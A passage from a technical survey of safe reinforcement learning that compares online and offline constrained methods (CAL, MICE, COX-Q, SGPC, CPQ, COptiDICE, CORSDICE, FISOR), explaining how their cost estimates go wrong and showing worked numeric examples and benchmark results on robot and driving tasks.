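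CAL also updated its networks more often, usually 20 times per environment step, while most of the other methods used their lower default rates. When Wu and colleagues gave the other methods up to 20 updates per step on two tasks, those methods earned higher rewards but did not satisfy the constraints any better. The extra updates therefore don't explain CAL's better safety on those tasks.

In a test on a commercial advertising platform, CAL also set bids for 47,244 advertisers and had to meet each advertiser's target return on investment. The policy could change only once a week. It was meant to maximize the advertisers' total payments, which in the fourth week were 226 in normalized units with CAL and 96 with the next best method. CAL also missed the fewest targets, but still missed about 17%.

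### Caution that hides the difference between actions

Deliberate overestimation in safe reinforcement learning predates CAL. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to predict the probability of failure and adds a loss term that raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. Policies with a low estimated probability of failure should then be safe in reality.

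*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) objects that this often inflates or flattens the cost estimates. The policy learns from differences in cost between actions, so a critic that marks everything as dangerous gives it little guidance. Suppose a careful action costs 1 and a risky one costs 5, but the risky one earns 2 more reward. With a multiplier of 1, the careful action scores higher by 2. If a cautious critic estimates the costs at 6 and 6.5, the risky action scores higher by 1.5, so the policy makes the more dangerous choice even though both estimates are too high. The multiplier will rise because both estimates look like violations, but it has to exceed 4 before the careful action scores higher again.

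The Uncertain Safety Critic method applies caution selectively. It scores each stored sample by how much a small change to that sample would alter the critic's weights. A high score means the critic is uncertain, so the method gives more weight to the loss term that makes the critic cautious. It doubles this weight if the predicted cost is above the batch average. It also finds the most uncertain samples and moves their estimates towards values interpolated from similar samples where the critic is confident.

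In the navigation task CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues compared the critics' cost maps with the true one. The error in the gradients that the policy follows was 0.10 for their critic, 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic and 1.95 for the conservative critic. This supports their objection to the conservative critic, although it was better at separating safe from unsafe areas overall.

The policies' results are less clear.

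| Task and cost threshold | Ordinary critic: reward, cost | Conservative critic: reward, cost | Uncertain Safety Critic: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1, 1 | 6.60, 1.02 | 6.56, 1.03 | 6.55, 0.96 |
| CarGoal2, 5 | 7.54, 5.65 | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.84, 5.05 |
| CarButton1, 5 | 5.12, 5.96 | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.38, 6.01 |
| CarButton2, 5 | 2.48, 4.04 | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.69, 6.32 |
| FetchReach, 5 | 1.98, 3.18 | −1.53, 3.91 | 3.92, 3.20 |
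| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 3.19, 0.32 | 4.13, 2.71 | 3.76, 0.20 |

Mean cost was higher with the conservative critic than with the ordinary one in four of the six tasks, so overestimating costs did not reliably make the policy safer. Policies trained with the Uncertain Safety Critic usually earned more reward than those trained with the other two, but their mean cost was also above the threshold in four tasks. Costs varied widely, with standard deviations above 2 in both button tasks.

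Overestimates of cost can also accumulate through bootstrapping, just as underestimates do. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts some of this risk by training its critics on the larger of two estimates. When it screens actions, it uses the highest estimate in the whole ensemble (6 in the earlier example of four estimates), so one low estimate can't make an action pass as safe. The critics' prediction errors were largest on HalfCheetah, where the screened policy was also more cautious.

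CAL handles the problem by making its cost estimate less conservative during training. The augmented Lagrangian keeps the policy near a local optimum, so new data accumulate there. The standard deviation of the critics' estimates then falls, and the upper bound approaches the true cost. Wu and colleagues observed both changes in their two example tasks.

However, this depends on the data and the training settings. Li and colleagues report that CAL quickly becomes too cautious on their tasks with 20 updates per step. They attribute this to their tasks' costs, which are either 0 or 1, whereas CAL's original locomotion tasks used the robot's speed as a continuous cost. So they ran CAL with one update per step in their comparison.

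### Extra costs near remembered dangers

Gao and colleagues raise the cost only in places that resemble earlier violations. Their method, MICE, stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. It then compares each new state with the ten most similar ones in this memory. If the distance to a stored state is l, their similarity is

0.001 / (l² + 0.001).

The similarity is 1 for identical states and about 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. The method sums the ten similarities, takes the square root and normalizes it to get an "intrinsic" cost. It then multiplies this cost by a factor β and adds the result to the real cost in the critic's target.

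To avoid excessive caution, MICE adjusts β by comparing the critic's estimate with the measured discounted cost of recent episodes:

β ← max{ 0, γⁿ ( β − α × (estimate − measured cost) / intrinsic cost ) }

Here n counts the updates and α is the step size. If β is 0.5, α is 0.1 and the intrinsic cost is 0.5, an estimate that is 1 too low raises β to 0.7 and one that is 1 too high lowers it to 0.3, before multiplying by γⁿ. This factor shrinks the extra cost toward zero over time, which the convergence proof requires. With γ = 0.99, it falls below 0.01 after 459 updates, so the formula can hardly correct an underestimate that appears late in training. The proof also assumes that the values are stored in a table and that every state and action is visited an unlimited number of times.

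Gao and colleagues tested MICE with six random seeds on four navigation and four locomotion tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. MICE had fewer violations than the PID Lagrangian method and three others, with similar or higher reward in most tasks. Its estimation error approached zero, while the other methods' critics kept underestimating cost.

Two further experiments help explain the improvement. When the researchers replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant, the reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Raising all estimates equally isn't enough, because the policy also needs to learn which states to avoid. The researchers also tried taking the larger of two cost critics' estimates, which reduced the underestimation in two navigation tasks but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the two networks, which would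 also limit how much an ensemble could help.

### Exploring where the cost is uncertain

An overly cautious policy can also stay that way, because it never learns that an action it avoids is safe. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses different estimates for collecting data and for learning. Its method, ORAC, explores with an upper bound on reward and a lower bound on cost. If the cost estimates for an action are 3, 4, 5 and 6, the mean minus one standard deviation is about 3.4. With this lower bound, the policy may try the action even if a cautious critic would rule it out, and the outcome then corrects the critics.

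ORAC deliberately explores actions whose cost may be underestimated, and it does not limit the cost incurred while collecting data. Li and colleagues add such a limit in their method COX-Q, which explores towards higher reward while the predicted cost is below the limit. If the predicted cost is above the limit, COX-Q changes the direction of exploration so that predicted cost doesn't rise and predicted reward doesn't fall.

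COX-Q also restricts how far exploration moves an action. Suppose the cost limit is 1, the predicted cost is 0.7, and each unit of movement is predicted to add 0.6. COX-Q then stops after 0.5 units, where the predicted cost reaches the limit. If the true cost starts at 0.9 and rises at the predicted rate, this step raises it to 1.2. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction relies on accurate cost estimates, which are often unavailable early in training. As a partial safeguard, COX-Q reduces the maximum step when the measured cost of recent data exceeds the limit.

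For learning, COX-Q uses five cost critics that each predict a range of possible total costs instead of one average. It pools these predictions and can drop the lowest ones. If the pooled values are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7, dropping one zero raises the average from 2 to 2.5. In the navigation tasks, where dropping too many values can slow learning, COX-Q keeps them all and estimates the cost from the higher half.

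Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on locomotion and navigation tasks with ten seeds. In navigation, COX-Q's estimation error converged to zero, while the other methods were either too cautious or unstable. COX-Q's exploration rule made little difference there, because reward and cost pointed in conflicting directions in fewer than 10% of early steps. They conclude that underestimation is the main bottleneck when costs are rare. In locomotion, however, the rule kept the cost incurred during data collection within the budget.

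They also trained a simulated car in three traffic scenarios and tested each policy in 2,000 episodes. ORAC used COX-Q's critics in this comparison, so the two differ mainly in how they explore.

| Scenario and measure | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking: collisions in tests | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Overtaking: timeouts in tests | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Overtaking: unsafe events in training | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
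| Intersection: collisions in tests | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| Intersection: timeouts in tests | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Intersection: unsafe events in training | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction: collisions in tests | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| T-junction: timeouts in tests | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| T-junction: unsafe events in training | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

A timeout means the car didn't reach its goal within 60 seconds, which is a direct sign of excessive caution. ORAC timed out in 44% of the overtaking tests even though it explored optimistically. COX-Q had fewer collisions than CAL in every scenario without becoming slow, but it had more unsafe events during training. Each method had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

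### Guidance that stops when the policy looks safe

The method in *SGPC* guides the policy towards a safer action only while the critic predicts a violation. In each sampled state, the method generates small random changes to the policy's action and gives every candidate the score

0.1 × size of the change + predicted cost above the limit.

The candidate with the lowest score becomes the reference, and the next update moves the policy towards it. For example, suppose the current action is predicted to exceed the limit by 1, so its score is 1. A change of 0.2 that reduces the predicted excess to 0.4 scores 0.42, and a change of 0.5 that removes the excess scores 0.05, so the action with the 0.5 change becomes the reference. If the current action is predicted to be safe, it scores 0 and remains the reference, so this method adds no further caution.

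A second multiplier μ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference. It grows while the policy needs guidance and doesn't fall afterwards. If the policy becomes unsafe again, the pull returns at full strength, even if the ordinary multiplier λ has since fallen.

Choosing the best of 16 or 64 candidates can favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. But the candidates lie close together, so their errors are probably similar, and the method need not choose the lowest estimate once several candidates are within the limit. The method also corrects the overall level of the estimates. If the critic's average is 1.5 and the average measured discounted cost is 2.5, it adds 1 to every estimate. This can't correct a wrong ranking. *SGPC* calls the correction a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and time horizons.

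The λ update does not use this correction. It also evaluates the cost of the reference action, while the program executes the policy's action in the environment. λ can therefore fall because the reference action looks safe, even though the policy still violates the constraint.

In all eight tasks, each run with five seeds, both versions of the method kept their mean cost below the limit of 25. In Walker2d, the SAC-based version earned a reward of 2,831 at a cost of 1.5, while SAC-Lagrangian earned 921 at a cost of 27.1. Without the pull towards the reference, the SAC-based version's reward fell to 861 and its cost rose to 14.0. The experiments did not test the method without the level correction, so the correction's contribution is unknown.

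Some results still suggest excessive caution. In PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 15, the SAC version got a reward of 19.4 at a cost of 4.1, while TD3 with a PID multiplier got 24.4 at a cost of 11.5, also within the limit. The comparison did not include CAL or COX-Q, so it doesn't show whether guidance works better than an ensemble of cost critics.

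## Fixed datasets and the stationary-distribution approach

Designers use offline learning when a half-trained policy would be too dangerous or expensive to try out, for instance on a vehicle or in a factory. Training then never tests the policy's chosen actions, so no new data corrects a critic that underestimates their safety cost.

### Two critics that have to guess

Both critics compute their targets using a value for the action the policy would choose in the next state. If the dataset doesn't include that action in that state, the critics have to extrapolate from the actions it does include.

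Suppose the data show a vehicle taking a bend at speeds of 4, 5 and 6, with reward values of 8, 10 and 12 and a cost value of 1 each time. Critics that extend these trends predict a reward value of 20 and a cost value of 1 at a speed of 10. But the vehicle would leave the road at that speed, so the true reward value is 5 and the true cost value is 9. If the score is the reward value minus 3 times the cost value, a speed of 10 has a predicted score of 17 and a true score of −22, while the best recorded action scores 9. The policy therefore chooses a speed of 10. Raising the multiplier above 3 doesn't help, because the cost critic predicts the same cost at every speed. If the cost limit is 2, the multiplier falls, because the predicted cost is below the limit.

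This error persists however long training lasts because no recorded step provides a target for a speed of 10. Unlike selection bias, it does not depend on random noise in the estimates. Bootstrapping then carries both wrong values back to earlier states.

The multiplier is also harder to update well than in online learning. There are no recent episodes in which to measure the cost, so the update has to rely on an estimate.

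### A second demand on the policy

The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data, where the critics' estimates are more reliable. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) point out in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this can conflict with the cost limit when the data include unsafe behaviour.

For example, suppose the data contain a safer action with a cost value of 10 and a riskier one with a cost value of 50, equally often. A policy that copies the data has an average cost of 30. To meet a limit of 25, the policy must choose the riskier action at most 37.5% of the time. If the designer caps the KL divergence from the data, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, at 0.02, the policy can reduce that share only to about 40%. Its average cost is then about 26, so no policy satisfies both the cap and the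 limit. A cap of 0.04 would allow a policy to satisfy both, but in a real task the designer doesn't know the right cap in advance.

Deleting the unsafe runs from the dataset would remove the conflict, but it would often remove the most rewarding actions too. Xu and colleagues want a method that combines the useful parts of safe and unsafe runs.

### BCQ-Lagrangian

BCQ is an offline method that maximizes reward alone. It trains a generative model to imitate the actions in the data and lets the policy make only small changes to actions sampled from this model. BCQ-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a multiplier. It still trains both critics, the policy and the multiplier together, as an online primal-dual method does.

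Xu and colleagues tested BCQ-Lagrangian on three simulated walking and running robots with a limit on motor torque. Half of each dataset came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. Its learning curves oscillated. A similar method, BEAR-Lagrangian, has one multiplier for the cost limit and another for closeness to the data. The two multipliers rose alternately, each adding weight to its own constraint, so the reward had less and less weight in training.

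These curves show unsteady training directly, which final scores cannot do. But Xu and colleagues attribute the unsteadiness to the conflict between the two demands, and this conflict would exist even with perfect critics. A third method, which they adapted from tasks with a few discrete actions, diverged on all three robots. They attribute the divergence to large value errors for actions outside the data.

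Later implementations, such as the one in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), use PID control to adjust BCQ-Lagrangian's multiplier. PID can damp oscillation, but it cannot correct an inaccurate cost estimate.

### Constraints-penalized Q-learning

The method that Xu and colleagues propose, constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ), treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. Before the main training, it fits a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded action into a short code. Actions unlike the data tend to get unusual codes, so CPQ can recognize them. Training then repeats three steps:

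1. The cost critic learns as usual, but an extra term in its loss raises the estimates for unfamiliar actions until they reach 1.5 times the cost limit.
2. The reward critic's target includes the next state's reward value only if the cost estimate there is within the limit. Otherwise CPQ replaces that value with zero.
3. The policy maximizes the reward value, again replaced with zero wherever the cost estimate exceeds the limit.

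Zero is a pessimistic value only because the method assumes that rewards are never negative.

CPQ has no multiplier that weighs cost against reward. Xu and colleagues first tried the usual policy update with Qʳ − λQᶜ, but it worked badly because raising the cost estimates for unfamiliar actions also raised them for familiar actions near the edge of the data. Dropping the multiplier removes one dependency, but the reward critic now learns directly from the cost critic's output. If the limit is 5, the present reward is 2, the next reward value is 30 and γ is 0.9, a rise in the cost estimate from 4.9 to 5.1 cuts the reward critic's target from 29 to 2, because the next reward value is no longer counted.

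In the torque experiments, CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian and kept its cost within the limit. The cost was sometimes well below the limit because the autoencoder had misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar. A theorem bounds the loss in reward, but it assumes that each update's error stays small, so it doesn't show that training is stable. The bound includes the factor 4γ/(1 − γ)³, which is about four million when γ is 0.99.

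### Optimizing visits instead of actions

COptiDICE, the method by Lee and colleagues, avoids training a policy and its critics against each other. Its main variable is the visit frequency u(s, a), the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s:

u(s, a) = (1 − γ) [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. On the earlier three-state chain with γ = 0.9, the frequencies are 0.1 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.081 for C, and the remaining 0.729 is for the time after the episode ends. Only C gives a reward, so the expected discounted reward is 0.081 × 10 / 0.1 = 8.1, the same as the critic's value for A.

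Reward and cost are both linear in u, so a linear programme can find the best frequencies. COptiDICE adds a penalty for deviating from the frequencies in the dataset, written u_D:

maximise Σ u(s, a) r(s, a) − α Σ u_D(s, a) f( u(s, a) / u_D(s, a) )

subject to

Σ u(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d

Σₐ u(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ × (arrivals in s) for every state s

u(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The arrivals are the sum of u(s̄, ā) P(s | s̄, ā) over all previous states and actions, where P is the transition probability. The second constraint, called the Bellman flow constraint, requires starts and arrivals to account for the visits to each state. Without it, the programme could assign visits to a rewarding state that the robot cannot reach.

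The function f is convex and zero at 1, for example f(w) = (w − 1)²/2, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0 this is the standard linear programme for constrained problems, and a positive α makes it nonlinear but keeps it convex.

### From the programme to a single minimization

The next step attaches a multiplier to each constraint: λ for the cost limit and ν(s) for the flow constraint in state s. Let w(s, a) = u(s, a)/u_D(s, a) be the visit ratio, which is above 1 if the new policy takes an action in a state more often than the data do. After rearranging, the Lagrangian is

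L = E_D[ w(s, a) e(s, a) − α f(w(s, a)) ] + (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀)] + λ(1 − γ)d

with e(s, a) = r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s).

E_D is an average over the dataset. The function ν acts like a state value, and e acts like an advantage for the penalized reward r − λc. Solving the problem requires maximizing the Lagrangian over w and minimizing it over λ and ν.

The maximization needs no training, because each ratio appears in its own separate term, we − αf(w). Setting the derivative to zero gives

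w*(s, a) = max{ 0, (f′)⁻¹( e(s, a)/α ) }.

For f(w) = (w − 1)²/2, the ratio is max{0, 1 + e/α}. With α = 2, an action with an advantage of e = 1 has a ratio of 1.5, one with an advantage of 0 has a ratio of 1, and one with an advantage of −3 has a ratio of 0, meaning it gets no visits.

Putting w* back into L leaves a single problem:

minimise over λ ≥ 0 and ν: E_D[ w* e − α f(w*) ] + (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀)] + λ(1 − γ)d

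This problem is convex because L is linear in λ and ν for any fixed w, and a maximum of linear functions is convex.

Finally, COptiDICE obtains a policy by weighted imitation. It trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, counting each one in proportion to w*.

### Which dependencies remain

The policy no longer influences any other part of training. The loss uses only recorded states, actions and next states, so no network has to estimate the value of an unseen action. A single function, ν, replaces the separate reward and cost critics.

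λ and ν still depend on each other, since λ changes the penalized reward that ν has to account for, and ν determines the visit ratios and with them the estimated cost. But both minimize the same function. In the linear model of a primal-dual method, the policy and the multiplier can circle a solution because one climbs the Lagrangian while the other descends it. Two variables that follow the exact gradient of one convex function downhill in small steps cannot do this.

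In practice ν is a neural network, and the loss is not convex in its weights. Lee and colleagues also compute e from one recorded next state instead of averaging over all possible next states. This makes the loss an upper bound on the true one unless each action has only one possible outcome.

COptiDICE departs further by limiting an upper bound on the cost instead of the estimate E_D[w*c]. An estimate from limited data can be too low, so a policy whose estimated cost meets the limit often exceeds it in the real environment. To compute the bound, COptiDICE reweights the recorded samples to make the cost as high as possible, while keeping the KL divergence from the original data below a budget ε and preserving the balance of visits. Suppose, ignoring that balance for simplicity, that 10% of the samples have a cost of 1 and the rest have none. With ε = 0.01, reweighting can raise the share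 of costly samples to about 14.5%. The upper bound is then about 0.145, so a policy with an estimated cost of 0.10 breaks a limit of 0.12.

Computing this bound requires another network and another adjustable number. The final algorithm updates all its parameters at every step. λ influences ν, ν determines the visit ratios, the ratios determine the upper bound, and the bound determines how λ changes. This loop excludes the policy and uses no unseen actions, but its components no longer minimize one common function. The argument against circling therefore does not cover the version of COptiDICE that Lee and colleagues recommend.

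### COptiDICE's experiments

Lee and colleagues first generated 10,000 random problems with 50 states and four actions each. They collected between 10 and 2,000 runs per problem, using a policy whose cost was slightly below or slightly above the limit of 0.1.

One comparison method estimated the transition probabilities from the data and solved the resulting problem exactly by linear programming. It severely violated the limit when data were scarce. Since this method trains no networks and has no coupling, its violations show that a fixed dataset alone is enough to produce unsafe policies. COptiDICE without the upper bound did better when the data came from a safe policy, but violated the limit badly when they came from an unsafe one. Only the version with the upper bound generally met the limit in both cases, though it earned somewhat less reward on the smallest datasets.

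The experiments also covered four simulated systems: a cart with a pole, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. In the main datasets, 80% of the runs met the constraint. COptiDICE again needed the upper bound to avoid frequent violations, and it earned much more reward than plain imitation. The coupled method, C-CRR, has a cost critic and a multiplier. On three of the four systems it didn't diverge but was too cautious, with a lower cost than imitation and clearly less reward. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coupling, because C-CRR updates its multiplier from the average cost value of the recorded actions instead of its own policy's actions.

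*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a broader test called DSRL, a benchmark of 38 tasks. The table shows average reward, scaled so that observed rewards range from 0 to 1, followed by average cost as a multiple of the limit. The three columns are groups of simulated robot and driving tasks.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive |
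|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe runs only | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 |
| CPQ | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37, 2.65 | 0.55, 2.55 | 0.58, 2.77 |

CPQ's results varied widely, from 12.5 times the cost limit in CarButton2 to almost no cost and almost no reward in the driving tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this variation to errors in estimating the cost of the trained policy. COptiDICE was less safe on average than BCQ-Lagrangian in the driving tasks and only somewhat safer in the other two groups. If the coupling of policy and critics were the main reason for unsafe policies, removing it, as COptiDICE does, should have helped more.

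The cost of most methods also fell as Liu and colleagues trained them on a larger share of each dataset, and BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ were noticeably sensitive to the amount of data. This fits an explanation based on extrapolation and estimation errors, but more data could also make joint training steadier.

### Why better training broke the cost estimate

COptiDICE builds on OptiDICE, which optimizes only reward and performs poorly in large continuous tasks. Later methods in this family train better because they use semi-gradients, which means they treat the next state's value ν(s′) as a constant when they adjust ν(s), as most critics do with their targets. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compared OptiDICE with a simple semi-gradient version, SemiDICE, on nine standard datasets without a cost limit. SemiDICE scored higher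 on eight of them, including one hopping-robot dataset where it scored 73.8 and OptiDICE scored 20.0.

But they also found that the semi-gradient changes what the ratio w means. In the original method, setting the derivative of the loss with respect to ν(s) to zero gives back the flow constraint:

Σₐ w(s, a) u_D(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ × (arrivals in s)

The arrivals come from the derivative of ν(s′), which the semi-gradient leaves out. SemiDICE also replaces the starting states with states from the whole dataset. The condition that remains is

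Σₐ w(s, a) u_D(s, a) = Σₐ u_D(s, a),

so the average of w over the recorded actions is exactly 1 in every state. The ratio now describes only how the new policy shifts probability between the actions in a state. It contains no information about how often the policy reaches that state.

Suppose a robot in the data turns left or right at a junction equally often. Turning right leads to a corridor where the only possible action costs 1. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted cost of the data is 0.45. A new policy that always turns right has a true cost of 0.9. SemiDICE doubles the weight of turning right at the junction, but the only action in the corridor keeps a weight of 1, so the estimated cost stays at 0.45. If the limit is 0.6, the multiplier falls when it should rise. The estimate would also be 0.45 for a policy that always turns left and never incurs a cost.

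This error doesn't affect methods that maximize reward alone. They use w only to decide which recorded actions to imitate in each state, and the relative weights of the actions are enough for that. SemiDICE even has an advantage over OptiDICE here, because it always gives at least one action in a recorded state a positive weight. OptiDICE can assign zero visits to every action in such a state, which leaves the policy without guidance there.

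### Recovering the missing state ratio

CORSDICE, Kim and colleagues' fix, still uses SemiDICE to learn the policy but adds a second calculation for the cost. This calculation uses the action ratio w(a|s) to find the state ratio w(s), which measures how often the new policy visits each state relative to how often that state appears in the data. The flow constraints provide one equation per state, which is enough to determine w(s). CORSDICE adds a convex objective only so that it can find this solution from samples.

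As in COptiDICE, this calculation gives a closed formula for the ratio and a minimization over a new value-like function μ(s). The formula contains an average over actions and next states inside a nonlinear function, so using a single sample would give a biased result. Another network, A(s), therefore learns the average first. CORSDICE then estimates the cost as E_D[w(s) w(a|s) c(s, a)] and uses it to update λ. In the junction example, w(s) is 2 for the corridor, so the estimate is 0.9, which is the correct value.

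Kim and colleagues tested the repair by predicting the returns of SemiDICE policies on three robots. The table shows the typical size of the error in their predictions and in those of DualDICE, an established method for evaluating policies offline.

| Estimator | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiDICE's ratio alone | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| With the recovered state ratio | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
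| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |

These are errors in predicted reward, but the calculation for cost is the same with c in place of r.

CORSDICE has a longer chain of dependencies than COptiDICE. λ affects SemiDICE's two value networks, which determine w(a|s). That ratio is used to learn A and μ, which give the state ratio and the cost estimate that updates λ. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the additional approximation can complicate training, but early learning curves on four tasks show fast and stable convergence.

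### CORSDICE on the DSRL benchmark

The next table uses the same measures as the earlier DSRL table, with scores from Kim and colleagues.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe runs only | 0.35, 0.68 | 0.49, 0.84 | 0.45, 0.18 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.56, 3.15 | 0.75, 1.78 | 1.33, 2.43 |
| COptiDICE | 0.48, 1.78 | 0.59, 1.47 | 0.73, 1.58 |
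| CORSDICE | 0.40, 0.71 | 0.54, 0.77 | 0.62, 0.85 |

CORSDICE was the only method to stay within the cost limit in all 38 tasks, and in each task group it earned more reward on average than imitating safe runs did. Its cost also fell when the limit was tighter, while the cost of other methods sometimes rose.

Kim and colleagues report the safe agent with the highest return or, if no agent was safe, the one with the smallest violation. This makes their results look somewhat better than a real user could expect, because finding that agent requires running the candidates in the environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid. The other methods had the same tuning budget and still broke the limit in many tasks, so the advantage of Kim and colleagues' method is probably real.

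The two sets of DSRL results also show how much a score can depend on the experimental setup. In the task that limits HalfCheetah's speed, BCQ-Lagrangian's cost was 18.2 times the limit in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 1.16 times the limit in those by Kim and colleagues, who trained ten times longer to make sure the older methods converged. BCQ-Lagrangian trains its critics, policy and multiplier together in both cases, so coupling alone cannot explain the larger violation.

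Kim and colleagues also tested a version of CORSDICE with a more expressive, diffusion-based policy under a single tighter limit. This version met the limit in all 26 tasks. So did the method by Zheng and colleagues, which trains its critics without using the policy.

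## Learning both value functions without the policy

A bootstrapped target includes a value for the next state, and coupled methods compute it from the action that the current policy would take there. In-sample learning computes it from the actions in the dataset instead, so the critics can be trained without a policy and the policy can be trained afterwards.

The simplest way to learn both value functions without the policy is to average over the recorded actions, but this gives the value of the behaviour that produced the data, and that behaviour may be poor. The critics should instead estimate the value of the best behaviour that the data support, without searching over actions that are not in the data.

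### Expectiles

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, do this with a statistic called an expectile. The average of a set of values x is the number m that minimizes the mean squared distance to them. The τ-expectile, for τ between 0 and 1, minimizes a lopsided version of the same quantity:

E[ k (x − m)² ], where k = τ if x is above m and k = 1 − τ if x is below m.

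Suppose the dataset contains two actions equally often in a state, with values 0 and 10. Their average is 5. The expectile m with τ = 0.9 satisfies 0.9 × (10 − m) = 0.1 × m, so m is 9, close to the higher value. A reversed expectile swaps the two weights, giving 0.1 × (10 − m) = 0.9 × m, so m is 1. Reward critics use the ordinary expectile because high rewards are good, and safety critics can use the reversed one because low safety values are good.

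An expectile still depends on how often each action occurs. If only one recorded action in ten is worth 10, the 0.9-expectile drops to 5, and raising τ to 0.99 brings it back to about 9.2. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, the learned value approaches the value of the best policy restricted to actions in the data. A higher τ also makes the regression harder, so they use 0.7 for walking robots and 0.9 for mazes. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) notes that the best τ often depends on the task and the dataset, which makes it hard to choose without trying policies out.

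Their method, implicit Q-learning, trains two reward networks:

- Vʳ(s) moves towards the τ-expectile of Qʳ(s, a) over the recorded actions.
- Qʳ(s, a) moves towards r + γVʳ(s′) under an ordinary squared error.

A single network trained with expectile regression would overvalue actions that sometimes lead to good states by chance. If one action leads to a state worth 10 half the time and a state worth 0 otherwise, its value is 5 before discounting, but the 0.9-expectile of its targets is 9. To avoid this, Qʳ first averages over chance outcomes, and Vʳ then takes the expectile over actions.

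The expectile matters most when no single recorded run is good from start to finish. On six maze tasks where a robot has to combine parts of different runs, implicit Q-learning scored 378 in total, compared with about 125 for a method that evaluates the behaviour in the data and improves on it once. On nine walking datasets, the totals were almost equal, at 692 and 685.

Once the critics are available, the algorithm trains the policy by weighted imitation, giving more weight to recorded actions with a high advantage. No information flows back from the policy to the critics, so the order of training doesn't affect what the critics learn. Training them all at the same time therefore doesn't couple the critics to the policy, and it can even help. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that implicit Q-learning lost 16.3% of its total return without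 simultaneous training of policy and values.

### The three stages of FISOR

Zheng and colleagues extend this approach to safety with FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline reinforcement learning). Like RCRL, FISOR aims to maximize reward in feasible states and minimize the worst violation in infeasible ones. While RCRL's safety critic evaluates the current policy, FISOR's estimates the lowest safety value that any policy can achieve with the recorded actions, so it has a fixed target.

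In the first stage, FISOR learns a state value Vʰ(s) and an action value Qʰ(s, a). Qʰ(s, a) is the worst violation that follows if the program takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. FISOR fits Vʰ(s) to the reversed 0.9-expectile of Qʰ(s, a) over the recorded actions, and fits Qʰ(s, a) to the right-hand side of the discounted Bellman equation for safety values given earlier.

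*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses the same reversed regression to learn a safety value function from recordings of extreme driving.

The second stage uses implicit Q-learning to learn reward values. It does not use the safety critic, so these values can include reward from actions that the finished policy must avoid.

In the third stage, FISOR trains the policy by imitating the recorded actions with these weights:

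| State | Action | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible, Vʰ(s) ≤ 0 | Safe, Qʰ(s, a) ≤ 0 | exp( α₁ Aʳ(s, a) ) |
| Feasible, Vʰ(s) ≤ 0 | Unsafe, Qʰ(s, a) > 0 | 0 |
| Infeasible, Vʰ(s) > 0 | Any | exp( −α₂ Aʰ(s, a) ) |

Aʳ is the reward advantage, and Aʰ = Qʰ − Vʰ is the safety advantage, which is negative for actions that are safer than the state's value indicates. Zheng and colleagues set α₁ to 3 and α₂ to 5 in every task. In a feasible state, a safe action has a weight of about 4.5 if its reward advantage is 0.5, and a weight of 1 if its reward advantage is 0. An unsafe action has a weight of 0, whatever its reward advantage.

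The policy is a diffusion model. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to a recorded action, and the network learns to predict that noise, with its squared error multiplied by the weight. To produce an action, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over five steps. It can represent several distinct good actions in one state, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, whereas a simpler policy might blend them and hit the obstacle. At deployment, FISOR draws 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest Qʰ.

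Each pair of value networks still bootstraps from its own estimates, and errors in either pair still reach the policy. But errors no longer pass from the policy back to either critic, or from one critic to the other.

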